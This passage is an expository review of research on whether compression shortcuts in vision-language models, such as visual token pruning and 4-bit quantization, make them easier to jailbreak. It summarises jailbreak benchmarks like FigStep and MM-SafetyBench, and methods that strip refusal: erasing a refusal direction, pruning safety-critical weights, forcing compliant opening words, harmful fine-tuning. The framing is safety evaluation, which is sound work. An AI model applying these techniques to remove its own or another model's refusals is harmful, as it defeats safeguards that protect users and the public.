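# Do Efficiency Shortcuts in Multimodal Models Erode Safety Behavior?

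## How the shortcuts work and how safety behavior is measured

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Running one is expensive, so developers often deploy a cheaper form of the model than the one they trained and tested. To make it cheaper, they drop part of the image data, approximate some of the arithmetic, store the model's numbers with less precision, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one. Studies of these shortcuts usually report how well the cheaper model does ordinary tasks, but far fewer report whether it still declines harmful requests and describes only what an image shows.

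In this literature, the full model is the original, with all its image data and original precision. A compressed model is the same model after one of the shortcuts has been applied.

### From image to reply

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 with about seven billion weights, is a common test subject. When a user uploads a photograph and asks what is on the table, the software first resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. A vision encoder, a neural network called CLIP, then divides it into a 24 × 24 grid and turns each cell into a vector, producing 576 vectors called visual tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026).

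The language model cannot process visual features directly, so a small network called the projector first converts each one into the kind of vector that represents a word. In the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix W, which turned the visual features Z into tokens H = W · Z. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a two-layer network instead. The converted tokens and the words of the question form one sequence. The language model, which is Vicuna v1.5 in LLaVA-1.5, processes this sequence and generates the reply one token at a time.

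Most of the computation comes from the length of that sequence. The language model uses attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. According to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2025), image, video or audio tokens make up over 80% of the sequence in most reasoning tasks. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA that processes larger images in tiles, needs up to 2,880 visual tokens for one image. Shao and colleagues calculate that a 90-minute video at ten frames per second and 1,000 tokens per frame would need 54 million tokens.

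### Where each shortcut acts

**Visual token pruning** drops or merges visual tokens without changing the model's weights. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a pruning method called TRIM on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Cutting 75% of the visual tokens reduced latency from 94 to 56 milliseconds and computation from 8.79 to 2.22 trillion operations. Memory use fell only from 14.66 to 14.51 gigabytes, because the model's seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning on Qwen3.5, a much newer model. Keeping 128 visual tokens cut the time needed to process the prompt by 51.0%, and the model retained 90.3% of its ordinary performance.

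Pruning methods remove tokens at different stages. According to *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025), DivPrune removes them before they enter the language model, while DART and FastV remove them at its second and third layers, respectively. Removing tokens earlier saves more computation, but removing them later lets the model first relate the image to the question. Either way, pruning also changes the attention weights of the remaining tokens. Attention weights sum to one, so if the deleted tokens held a share M of the attention, the model divides the remaining weights by 1 − M. For example, deleting a background that held 20% of the attention makes every remaining weight a quarter larger.

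Wang and colleagues sort the methods by what guides the choice of tokens:

- *The image alone.* FasterVLM and HiPrune rank visual tokens by the attention they attract within the image and keep the top of the list. A photograph of a dog on a lawn keeps mostly dog, whatever the user asks.
- *The question.* TRIM and SparseVLM rank visual tokens by how strongly they relate to the user's words. If the user asks about the fence behind the dog, the fence should survive.
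- *Learned queries.* LLaVA-Mini and MQT-LLaVA use a few trained vectors that gather information from all the visual tokens, and the language model reads only those vectors. LLaVA-Mini squeezes the image into a single one.

"Pruning" does not describe learned queries well, because the model needs training to use them. LLaVA-Mini and LLaVA-1.5 are therefore trained differently, and a difference in safety between them could come from the training. Many released models have a milder form of this problem. The InternVL and Qwen2 series merge visual tokens four to one by design, so even the full model has some compression built in.

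**Sparse attention** keeps every token but skips some of the comparisons between tokens. Because the sequence stays the same length, Shao and colleagues don't count it as token compression.

**Cache shortening** acts while the model generates text. To avoid recomputing the whole sequence for each new token, the model stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this takes about half a megabyte per token, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes for one image. The memory use is small for a single user but becomes large with long videos or busy servers. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV delete the entries that receive little attention. Developers can also quantize the cache, which keeps every entry but stores it at lower precision.

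**Quantization** stores numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh et al., 2026) applied min-max rounding to several models. This scheme spreads the 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest weights in a group. For a group of four weights, −0.70, −0.12, 0.03 and 0.80, the levels are 0.10 apart, and the stored weights become −0.70, −0.10, 0.00 and 0.80. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 1, the exact weighted sum is −0.05 and the rounded one is −0.10. Rounding does little harm when the error is small compared with the exact sum, but here the error is as large as the sum.

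Quantization reliably saves memory but does not always save time. *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) profiled three models of about eight billion weights on one A100 graphics processor. Storing the weights in 8 bits cut memory use by about 43%, and NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels, cut it by about 65%. None of the compressed models answered faster. The median time per answer for Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 77 milliseconds to 130 with NF4 and to 291 with 8 bits. Rehman and Shafique attribute the slowdown to the software they tested, not to quantization in general.

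**Weight pruning** sets some weights to zero. Elluru and colleagues used the Wanda method, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. For example, Wanda would remove a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 0.1 (score 0.05) before a weight of 0.1 with an input of size 2 (score 0.2). The zeros save time or memory only if the software and hardware can skip them.

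**Distillation** trains a smaller student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. The student has its own weights and may not refuse the requests the teacher refuses. For this reason, *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024), a survey of text-only models, recommends fine-tuning the student again after distillation.

### Jailbreak tests

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that the model complies with, so lower is safer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines.

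*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) moves the harmful part of a request from the text into the image. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, including illegal activity, fraud and health consultation. They extracted the key phrase from each question and made three images: a generated picture of it, the phrase in black letters on white, and the two stacked. They then rephrased the question to refer to the product or activity in the image without naming it. This produced 5,040 image-text pairs. A GPT-4-aided procedure labels the models' replies.

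Compliance varies widely between scenarios. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with about 5% of the plain-text questions on illegal activity, and with 77% when the stacked image carried the key phrase. On health consultation it complied with 91% even without an image. A model that already answers nearly everything in a scenario can't get much worse there, so an average over all 13 scenarios can understate a real change in the others. Test size also varies, because the benchmark has a small version of 504 pairs. Nearly all the rates that Wang and colleagues report on the benchmark match whole counts out of 504, which suggests that they used this version.

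*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) puts the whole harmful request in the image. Gong and colleagues collected 500 harmful questions on ten topics and turned each into a heading, such as "Steps to manufacture illegal drugs", printed above three empty numbered items. The accompanying text is harmless and asks the model to fill in the list. They call their question set SafeBench, a name it shares with an unrelated benchmark from 2024.

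Unlike FigStep, JailBreakV-28K puts much of the attack in the text. It combines images with jailbreak texts of the kind that succeed against text-only models. Visual token pruning leaves this text intact, so it is unlikely to affect the two tests equally.

### Who decides that a reply is harmful

Each of these tests needs a judge, meaning a model or rule that labels every reply as harmful, safe or a refusal. The simplest judge is keyword matching, which searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it counts "I'm sorry to hear that. Here are the steps" as a refusal and a polite change of subject as compliance. A judge model reads the request and the reply together and can tell these cases apart, though its labels depend on its instructions. Researchers can check both methods against human labels, but these are slow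 to collect, and people disagree about borderline replies.

Different labeling methods can give the same reply opposite labels. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a pruned model answered a question about an image related to military vehicles or weapons with a list of generic steps: research and analysis, design, prototyping and testing. Wang and colleagues count this as a successful jailbreak. Keyword matching would also label it that way, since the reply contains no refusal. A human labeler might well call it harmless, because nobody could build anything from it.

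Incoherent replies are a bigger problem for studies of compression. Gong and colleagues define a model as safe on a forbidden request if its reply does not serve the purpose of the request, so nonsense counts as safe. Elluru and colleagues found that compressed models often write text that looks like a refusal but makes no sense, so they had a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort replies into genuine refusals, incoherent failures and coherent compliance. If a compressed model gives incoherent replies to a tenth of the prompts, some of which it used to refuse and some of which it used to answer, its attack success rate and its rate of genuine refusals both fall. Both figures are correct, but the first looks like an improvement and the second looks like damage.

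The same judge model can give very different results depending on the metric. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to compute two safety scores for the same models. On a jailbreak set called HADES, the full Qwen-2.5-VL got 8.49% on the refuse-to-answer rate and 60.75% on the other score, HOR. Higher is better on both. Wang and colleagues reported an average attack success rate that combines three benchmarks, each judged by a different procedure: GPT-4o-mini for MM-SafetyBench, keywords followed by GPT-4o-mini for FigStep, and the safety classifier Llama-Guard for JailBreakV-28K.

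Newer benchmarks try to fix this. *SafeBench* (2024) has several language models deliberate like a jury, and *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with separate assessments of whether the reply is reliable, how much risk it exposes and how sound the model's defensive behavior is. A judge's errors matter more when they affect the full and compressed models unequally. This is probably the case with keyword matching, because the compressed model writes more of the garbled replies that this method misclassifies.

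### Hallucination tests

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Most tests for it use closed questions and need no judge.

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in an image, and is scored by accuracy. AMBER has similar questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate. HallusionBench uses visual illusions and images that conflict with what the language model would guess from the words alone. Rehman and Shafique ran 9,000 questions from POPE, 14,216 from AMBER and 951 from HallusionBench. For each question, they took the permitted answer that the model scored as most probable instead of letting it write freely. This method needs no judge, but it leaves out part of the behavior that users see.

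CHAIR measures hallucination in free descriptions by comparing the objects a model mentions with the objects in the picture. It reports the share of mentions that are hallucinated and the share of descriptions with at least one hallucination. For the full LLaVA-1.5-7B, these were 24.7% and 60.6% on 500 images in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026). A model can improve both figures by mentioning fewer objects. In the same study, one heavily pruned version lowered the second figure to 45.2%, but it mentioned a third fewer objects and named only 51.3% of those present, against 76.6% for the full model. CHAIR scores therefore mean little without the share of objects present that the model names. Length limits cause a related problem. When Rehman and Shafique capped descriptions in the open-ended part of AMBER at 256 tokens, 88% of them hit the cap.

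Nearly all the evidence on compression and safety concerns still images. Studies of compressed audio measure accuracy, not refusal. *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models* (2025) reports that two audio models kept their ordinary scores with a quarter of their tokens. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that a compressed model can score well overall yet lose severe amounts of accuracy on particular kinds of question. For video, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, found that five models usually failed to mention violent, criminal or pornographic material inserted into a clip. They partly attribute this to sparse frame sampling and reduced tokens, but they did not compare a full model with its compressed form.

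### Comparing a model with its compressed form

Any shortcut that damages a model badly enough will damage its safety too. A more worrying case is differential degradation, in which a safety measure falls while capability, the score on ordinary tasks, stays within a stated tolerance. An operator who checks only capability would miss it. Rehman and Shafique set the tolerance at two percentage points, or 30 questions, on MMStar, a set of 1,500 general questions about images. They describe this as a practical reporting threshold, not a statistical test of equivalence. A stricter or looser tolerance can change which models count as differentially degraded, so claims of differential degradation have to state the tolerance used.

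Averages can also conceal movement in both directions. If a compressed model newly complies with 40 prompts and newly refuses 40 others, its attack success rate stays exactly where it was. A paired comparison catches this, because it looks at the full and the compressed model prompt by prompt. Rehman and Shafique's results for the model Idefics3 on POPE, at full precision and in the 4-bit NF4 format, show the method:

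| | 4-bit model right | 4-bit model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Full model right** | about 7,600 | 257 |
| **Full model wrong** | 145 | about 1,000 |

Accuracy fell by 1.24 points, a net loss of 112 correct answers out of 9,000. In total, 402 answers changed, 257 from right to wrong and 145 from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only those 402, since questions on which both models agree don't show the direction of change. If rounding changed answers at random, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, so about 201 would go from right to wrong, with a standard deviation of about 10. The observed 257 is more than five standard deviations above that. After correction for the study's 36 comparisons, the p-value is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The same table works for a jailbreak test, with "refused" and "complied" in place of "right" and "wrong".

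The test can miss a real shift when there are only a handful of changed prompts. It also treats every prompt as independent, but MM-SafetyBench uses each question three times with different images, so its 5,040 pairs contain less information than 5,040 independent pairs would. If replies are sampled randomly, a model can also answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by always taking the most probable next token. When they repeated some runs of their own defense, the attack success rate still varied by about half a point, partly because the judge model was inconsistent.

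A significant result also doesn't show that the effect is specific to the shortcut, because any small disturbance of the weights might flip some refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a study of text-only models, addresses this by comparing quantization with matched perturbations.

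## Theory: why refusal might fail before capability, and why it might not

Compression might damage refusal before it damages general capability for several reasons, but each has a serious objection. Most of the experiments behind these reasons used text-only models. They are still relevant to vision-language models because the part that writes the refusal is usually a text model that has been trained further, such as Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5.

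### What compression methods minimize

Many quantization methods work one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W, and the method looks for rounded weights Q(W) that keep the output close to the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the error as

E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²_F

Q(X) is the rounded input, and the F means summing the squared entries of the difference. Wanda, the weight-pruning method, has an objective of the same form but sets weights to zero instead of rounding. The inputs X come from a small calibration set, usually of ordinary text. Wee and colleagues used 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

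E does not measure refusal, and inputs that calibration text rarely activates contribute little to it. Suppose one input to a layer has size 1 in calibration text and about the same size in harmful requests, while another has size 0.1 in calibration text and size 3 in harmful requests. An error of 0.02 in the first input's weight adds 0.0004 to E, the same as an error of 0.2 in the second's. On a harmful request, the first error shifts the layer's output by about 0.02 and the second shifts it by 0.6.

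Perplexity, the usual check after quantization, has the same weakness. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. In the text-only tests by Wee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 6.14 before instruction and safety training and 7.23 after it, so choosing between the two versions by perplexity would favor the one without safety training.

The same tests offer some direct evidence that the objective matters. When OSTQuant, a recent method, rounded the chat model's weights and activations to 4 bits, average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 68.0% to 65.3%, and accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety, fell from 62.6% to 57.5%. Wee and colleagues then changed the objective to pull the compressed model toward the chat model and push it away from the version without safety training. SafetyBench accuracy recovered to 60.1%, and ordinary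 accuracy stayed about the same. Results varied by model. On Qwen2-7B the new objective gained only 0.3 points, and on Llama-2-7B OSTQuant had lowered accuracy less on SafetyBench (1.1 points) than on ordinary tasks (about 2). SafetyBench also measures correct answers rather than refusals.

Other shortcuts also don't explicitly preserve refusal. Distillation trains a model to imitate its teacher on whatever prompts the developer supplies, and visual token pruning keeps the tokens that look important while attention shifts to those that remain. This doesn't necessarily damage refusal. If refusal depends on the same weights as ordinary skill, protecting the skill protects refusal too. The argument that refusal fails first therefore holds only if refusal depends on something that ordinary inputs seldom use.

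### How little refusal might depend on

Three findings from 2024, all on text-only models, made that premise plausible. Later work has qualified each of them.

As a language model processes a token, it carries a vector of activations from layer to layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) identifies one direction in the space of these vectors that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Researchers find this direction, r, by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones and scaling the result to length one. When they erase it by replacing each vector x with x − (x · r)r, the model stops refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.

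If one number, x · r, largely decides whether the model refuses, a compression error that lowers it could weaken refusal and change almost nothing else. A random error is unlikely to do this. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random error typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. The finding that an attacker can remove refusal with little effort therefore doesn't show that rounding will weaken it.

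According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may thus still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. After the safety direction was erased, however, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

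Compression seems to leave the refusal direction in place. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites work by Chhabra and Khalili (2025) in which the direction barely changed under two kinds of quantization, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. A model's position along the direction can still shift, but the shift is a poor guide to behavior. In the same study, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved 0.80 units away from refusal in a setting where it complied more often, and 1.42 units in a setting where its compliance did not change significantly.

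Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to open its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Forcing the chat models to open with the first words of a harmful answer raised the share from near zero to over 50%.

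Safety training therefore changed these models largely by changing their choice of opening words. Qi and colleagues explain that the model learns from its own replies, which almost always begin with a refusal, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing a harmful answer. A compression error that changes one early token could then change the whole reply. Such an error could also affect ordinary tests, since the answer to a multiple-choice question depends on one token.

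Other training methods produce deeper refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses harmful text at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. A staged training scheme raised the average from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, but the signal is easy to detect only when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn.

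**Sparse weight regions.** In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models separately for its effect on refusals and on ordinary answers, then removed weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. In the 7-billion-weight model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to close to 100%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%. The full model scored 58%, so a score near 50% is a noticeable loss, but accuracy fell to about 35% when the top safety weights were removed regardless of their other uses.

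Ordinary pruning does not select weights this way. The best results came from excluding the roughly 5% of weights that matter most for ordinary answers. A weight outside that group can still rank in the top half, so a method that removes 50% of the weights would keep it.

It is also unclear whether a fixed safety region exists. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with ten different sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap as the number of weights common to all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. It was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most settings. In one case on Llama-2-7B, it fell from 0.29 to 0.18 after they removed the weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing, so the regions have a common core, but much of it also serves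 ordinary skill. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) likewise found that the directions with the strongest effect on safety amplify both useful and harmful behavior. The more safety and ordinary skill overlap, the harder it is for compression to damage one and spare the other.

### Decisions near the boundary

Whatever mechanism produces a refusal, the model still has to choose its tokens. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and under greedy decoding it picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the leading candidates for the first token are "I", as in "I cannot help", and "Sure". The refusal margin is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". If compression shifts the margin by 0.5 toward compliance, a margin of 0.4 becomes −0.1 and the reply begins with "Sure", while a margin of 5 becomes 4.5 and the reply still begins with "I". If the model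 instead samples between the two tokens, the shift raises the chance of "Sure" from 40% to 52% in the first case and from 0.7% to 1.1% in the second.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) puts this into a formula for text-only reward models, which score replies so a developer can pick the better of two. If compression adds a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ to a margin m, the decision flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a margin of 0.4 flips 21% of the time and a margin of 5 practically never does. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula is approximate and, in a further check, overpredicted flips in all four cases.

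Two other studies of text-only models found the same concentration. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the full model gave its preferred answer a probability below 70% on 16% of the questions. Those questions accounted for at least 86% of the flips in each of four quantized versions. However, one 4-bit version also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers about which the full model was at least 90% confident. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantization without any change in the overall bias score, and that uncertainty strongly drove these switches.

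This explains which decisions flip, but refusals should flip more often than ordinary answers only if they lie closer to the boundary. Blunt requests for bomb-making instructions probably don't lie near it, because chat models decline them so uniformly. Jailbreaks are more likely to, because attackers revise them until the model complies and often stop there. Hard exam questions can also lie near the boundary, so the comparison depends on which prompts each test includes.

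Compression may also shrink margins instead of adding noise to them. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* reports that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found this in sixteen models. Shrinking alone never flips a reply under greedy decoding, because a smaller positive margin is still positive. But when replies are sampled, reducing a margin from 2 to 1 raises the chance of "Sure" from 12% to 27%.

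### Why refusal might hold

An unbiased error pushes some refusals toward compliance and some compliant replies toward refusal. If similar numbers of prompts lie just on either side of the boundary between refusal and compliance, the refusal rate stays about the same. This argument is weakest for the safest models. If a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts, only two can flip to refusal, so even an unbiased error will tend to raise compliance.

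Rounding error in the weights is also the same for every prompt. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes weight quantization as a single change to the weights, fixed after calibration. A compressed model's behavior can therefore shift in the same direction on many prompts, and testing more prompts won't average out the shift. The text-only comparison with matched perturbations found shifts in opposite directions in two models, while the shifts from random errors of the same size averaged close to zero.

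Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested how much random change to a model's weights refusal can withstand. They used four text-only chat models, including the 7-billion-weight Vicuna v1.5. They moved the weights θ to θ + αd, where d is a random direction scaled so that α = 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its size. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of replies without refusal phrases. This rate stayed at its original level around α = 0, then rose abruptly at a distance that differed between models. Scores on math, history and policy questions peaked at α = 0 and declined gradually away from it. Within the flat region, which Peng and colleagues call a safety basin, capability therefore declines before refusal does.

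By a rough calculation, 4-bit rounding falls at α ≈ 0.09 on this scale. If the weights in a group of 64 follow a bell curve, rounding them to 16 evenly spaced levels produces an error about 9% as large as the weights. Peng and colleagues describe the models as completely broken beyond α = 0.5, but the basin ends before that and its width varies. The basin also describes only random directions, as *AsFT* (2025) specifies in its formal definition. Moving the weights in a chosen direction is far more dangerous. For example, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to 85.2%. Ordinary rounding error isn't aimed at refusal, but it isn't random either, because it depends on the weights.

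In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared rounding with random noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model. The full model's attack success rate was 10.7% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with a classifier that judges whether each reply carries out the request.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | Ordinary accuracy | HarmBench attack success | Replies without a refusal phrase |
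|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 41.3% |
| Noise in the weights | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Noise in the activations | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 31.5% |

At equal perplexity, rounding looks much worse for safety than noise in the weights, but it also reduced accuracy more. When noise in the activations reduced accuracy about as much as rounding did, it produced the same attack success rate, although rounding still removed more refusal phrases. Whether quantization appears to damage refusal disproportionately therefore depends partly on whether the comparison holds perplexity or accuracy constant.

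Finally, a weaker model may be less able to carry out a harmful request. FigStep, for example, works only if the model can read the instructions printed in the image, though a model that can't read them may also fail to recognize that they are harmful. When Liu, Wu and colleagues increased the activation noise further, the model refused less often but did not become more useful to an attacker. The share of replies without a refusal phrase rose to 56.0%, while HarmBench attack success fell to 23.3%.

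Existing jailbreaks can also stop working for reasons unrelated to safety. Peng and colleagues found that slight random changes to the weights defeated many prompts written for the original model, though for Llama-2 they had only four working prompts to test. An attacker could write new prompts for the compressed model.

### What each argument predicts

If attack success rose after compression while accuracy held steady, three explanations would fit equally well: the compression objective doesn't account for safety, the mechanism behind refusal is easily damaged, or the model's refusal decisions have narrow margins. Telling them apart requires prompt-level results, tests at several levels of compression, or a change to the compression method.

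| Argument | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| The objective ignores refusal | Safety falls while perplexity and accuracy hold, and adding refusals to the calibration data or the objective reduces the fall. |
| Refusal depends on little machinery | Refusal breaks before capability, and changes in the first token or along the refusal direction track changes in behavior. |
| Close decisions flip first | Flips cluster among prompts that the full model narrowly refused or narrowly answered. Jailbreaks change more than blunt requests. |
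| The error has no preferred direction | The effect changes sign between models and between compressed versions of one model. Models that refuse nearly everything drift toward compliance. |
| Refusal sits in a safety basin | Mild compression lowers capability slightly and leaves refusal alone. Severe compression makes refusal collapse suddenly. |
| A weaker model does less harm | Attack success falls along with capability, incoherent replies become more common, and attacks that depend on reading the image lose the most. |

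## Before-and-after tests of visual token pruning

Visual token pruning doesn't change the model's weights, so any change in refusal must come from the missing image data and the way attention shifts to what remains. Two studies from 2026 measured refusal before and after pruning. Wang and colleagues found that six common pruning methods made LLaVA-1.5-7B easier to jailbreak. Gu and colleagues found that their own pruning method, which they designed to improve safety, made two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, refuse more often. Several ordinary methods that they ran for comparison sharply reduced refusal on one of their three benchmarks, so the two studies conflict less than their main results suggest.

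### Six methods on LLaVA-1.5

Wang and colleagues pruned 75% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 576 to 144, with each of six methods and with random selection. They measured attack success on three jailbreak benchmarks and capability on four ordinary ones (MMBench, MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench and ScienceQA). They reported only averages for SparseVLM. All figures below are percentages.

| Version | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K | Average attack success | Average capability |
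|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 59.4 | 51.6 | 51.1 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | 56.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| TRIM | 65.9 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 62.3 | 63.8 |
| FitPrune | 71.4 | 61.2 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| SparseVLM | – | – | – | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| HiPrune | 69.4 | 57.2 | 52.9 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| PruMerge | 70.0 | 60.6 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM | 72.0 | 63.0 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 64.3 |

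All six methods raised average attack success, by 5.8 to 9.2 points, and lowered capability, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. With a tolerance of two points on capability, four of the six (TRIM, FitPrune, HiPrune and FasterVLM) show differential degradation. FasterVLM is the clearest case, since its attack success rose 9.2 points while its capability fell only 0.2 points.

The increases were largest on the benchmarks that put the attack in the image, at 6.5 to 12.7 points on MM-SafetyBench and 5.6 to 11.4 on FigStep. On JailBreakV-28K, which is largely text-based, they were 1.8 to 7.9 points. The JailBreakV-28K rates fit whole numbers of replies out of 280 prompts, so HiPrune's 1.8-point increase there amounts to five replies.

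If the prompts are treated as independent, the standard error of a difference between two of the averages is roughly two points. The six increases are about three to four and a half standard errors, while the small improvement under random pruning is within the noise. A paired comparison would be more sensitive, but Wang and colleagues report only rates, not how many individual prompts changed outcome. The three methods guided by the user's question average 62.7% and the three guided by the image alone average 61.6%. That gap is too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that question-guided methods do the most damage on average.

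Removing more tokens also reduced safety before it reduced capability. Up to a pruning rate of 80%, attack success rose while capability stayed roughly level. Beyond 95%, attack success and capability both fell by about 40%, because the model could no longer recognize much of the image, including any harmful content.

### Attention on harmful tokens

Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to which tokens the methods discard. Pruning methods keep the tokens that look important, usually those showing the main object or printed words, and drop the background. The harmful content in a jailbreak image tends to be in the main object, so pruning concentrates the model's attention on it.

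They divide the visual tokens into a harmful set and a benign set. A token with key vector k receives attention in proportion to exp(q · k), where q is the query vector of the token that is reading the image. If S is the sum of these terms over the harmful tokens and N is the sum over the benign ones, the share of visual attention on harmful tokens is

ρ = S / (S + N)

Suppose S = 1 and N = 3, so harmful tokens hold a quarter of the visual attention. If pruning removes only background tokens that contribute 2 to N, the harmful tokens' share rises to 1/2 solely because N has fallen to 1. If pruning instead removes three quarters of all tokens at random, S falls to about 0.25 and N to about 0.75, so the share stays at 1/4. This would explain why random pruning did not raise attack success.

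The formula leaves out the text tokens, which compete for the same attention. Wang and colleagues say that including them would only add terms to the denominator, but those terms can be large. *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction gets more than 80% of the attention in the deeper layers of several LLaVA models. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), which introduced the pruning method FastV, found that the system prompt alone took 85% of the attention in the deep layers.

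Adding text worth 16 to the example changes the result considerably. The harmful share starts at 5.0% (1/20). Removing the background raises it only to 5.6% (1/18), while random pruning lowers it to 1.5% (0.25/17) because none of the text is pruned. The explanation therefore works best in the early layers, where visual tokens still receive much of the attention.

Random pruning should also help somewhat even without the text if the harmful content sits in very few tokens. If there is a single harmful token, pruning removes it three times out of four, and its share drops to zero. The fourth time, it survives among fewer other tokens, and its share rises to 57%. On average, its share falls from 25% to 14%. The measurements tend to support this. On MM-SafetyBench, attack success was 59.4% for the full model, and under random pruning it was 60.1% at a rate of 50%, 58.3% at 70%, 55.6% at 80% and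 52.2% at 90%. This looks more like a slow decline than the stability up to 80% that Wang and colleagues describe.

### Tests of the explanation

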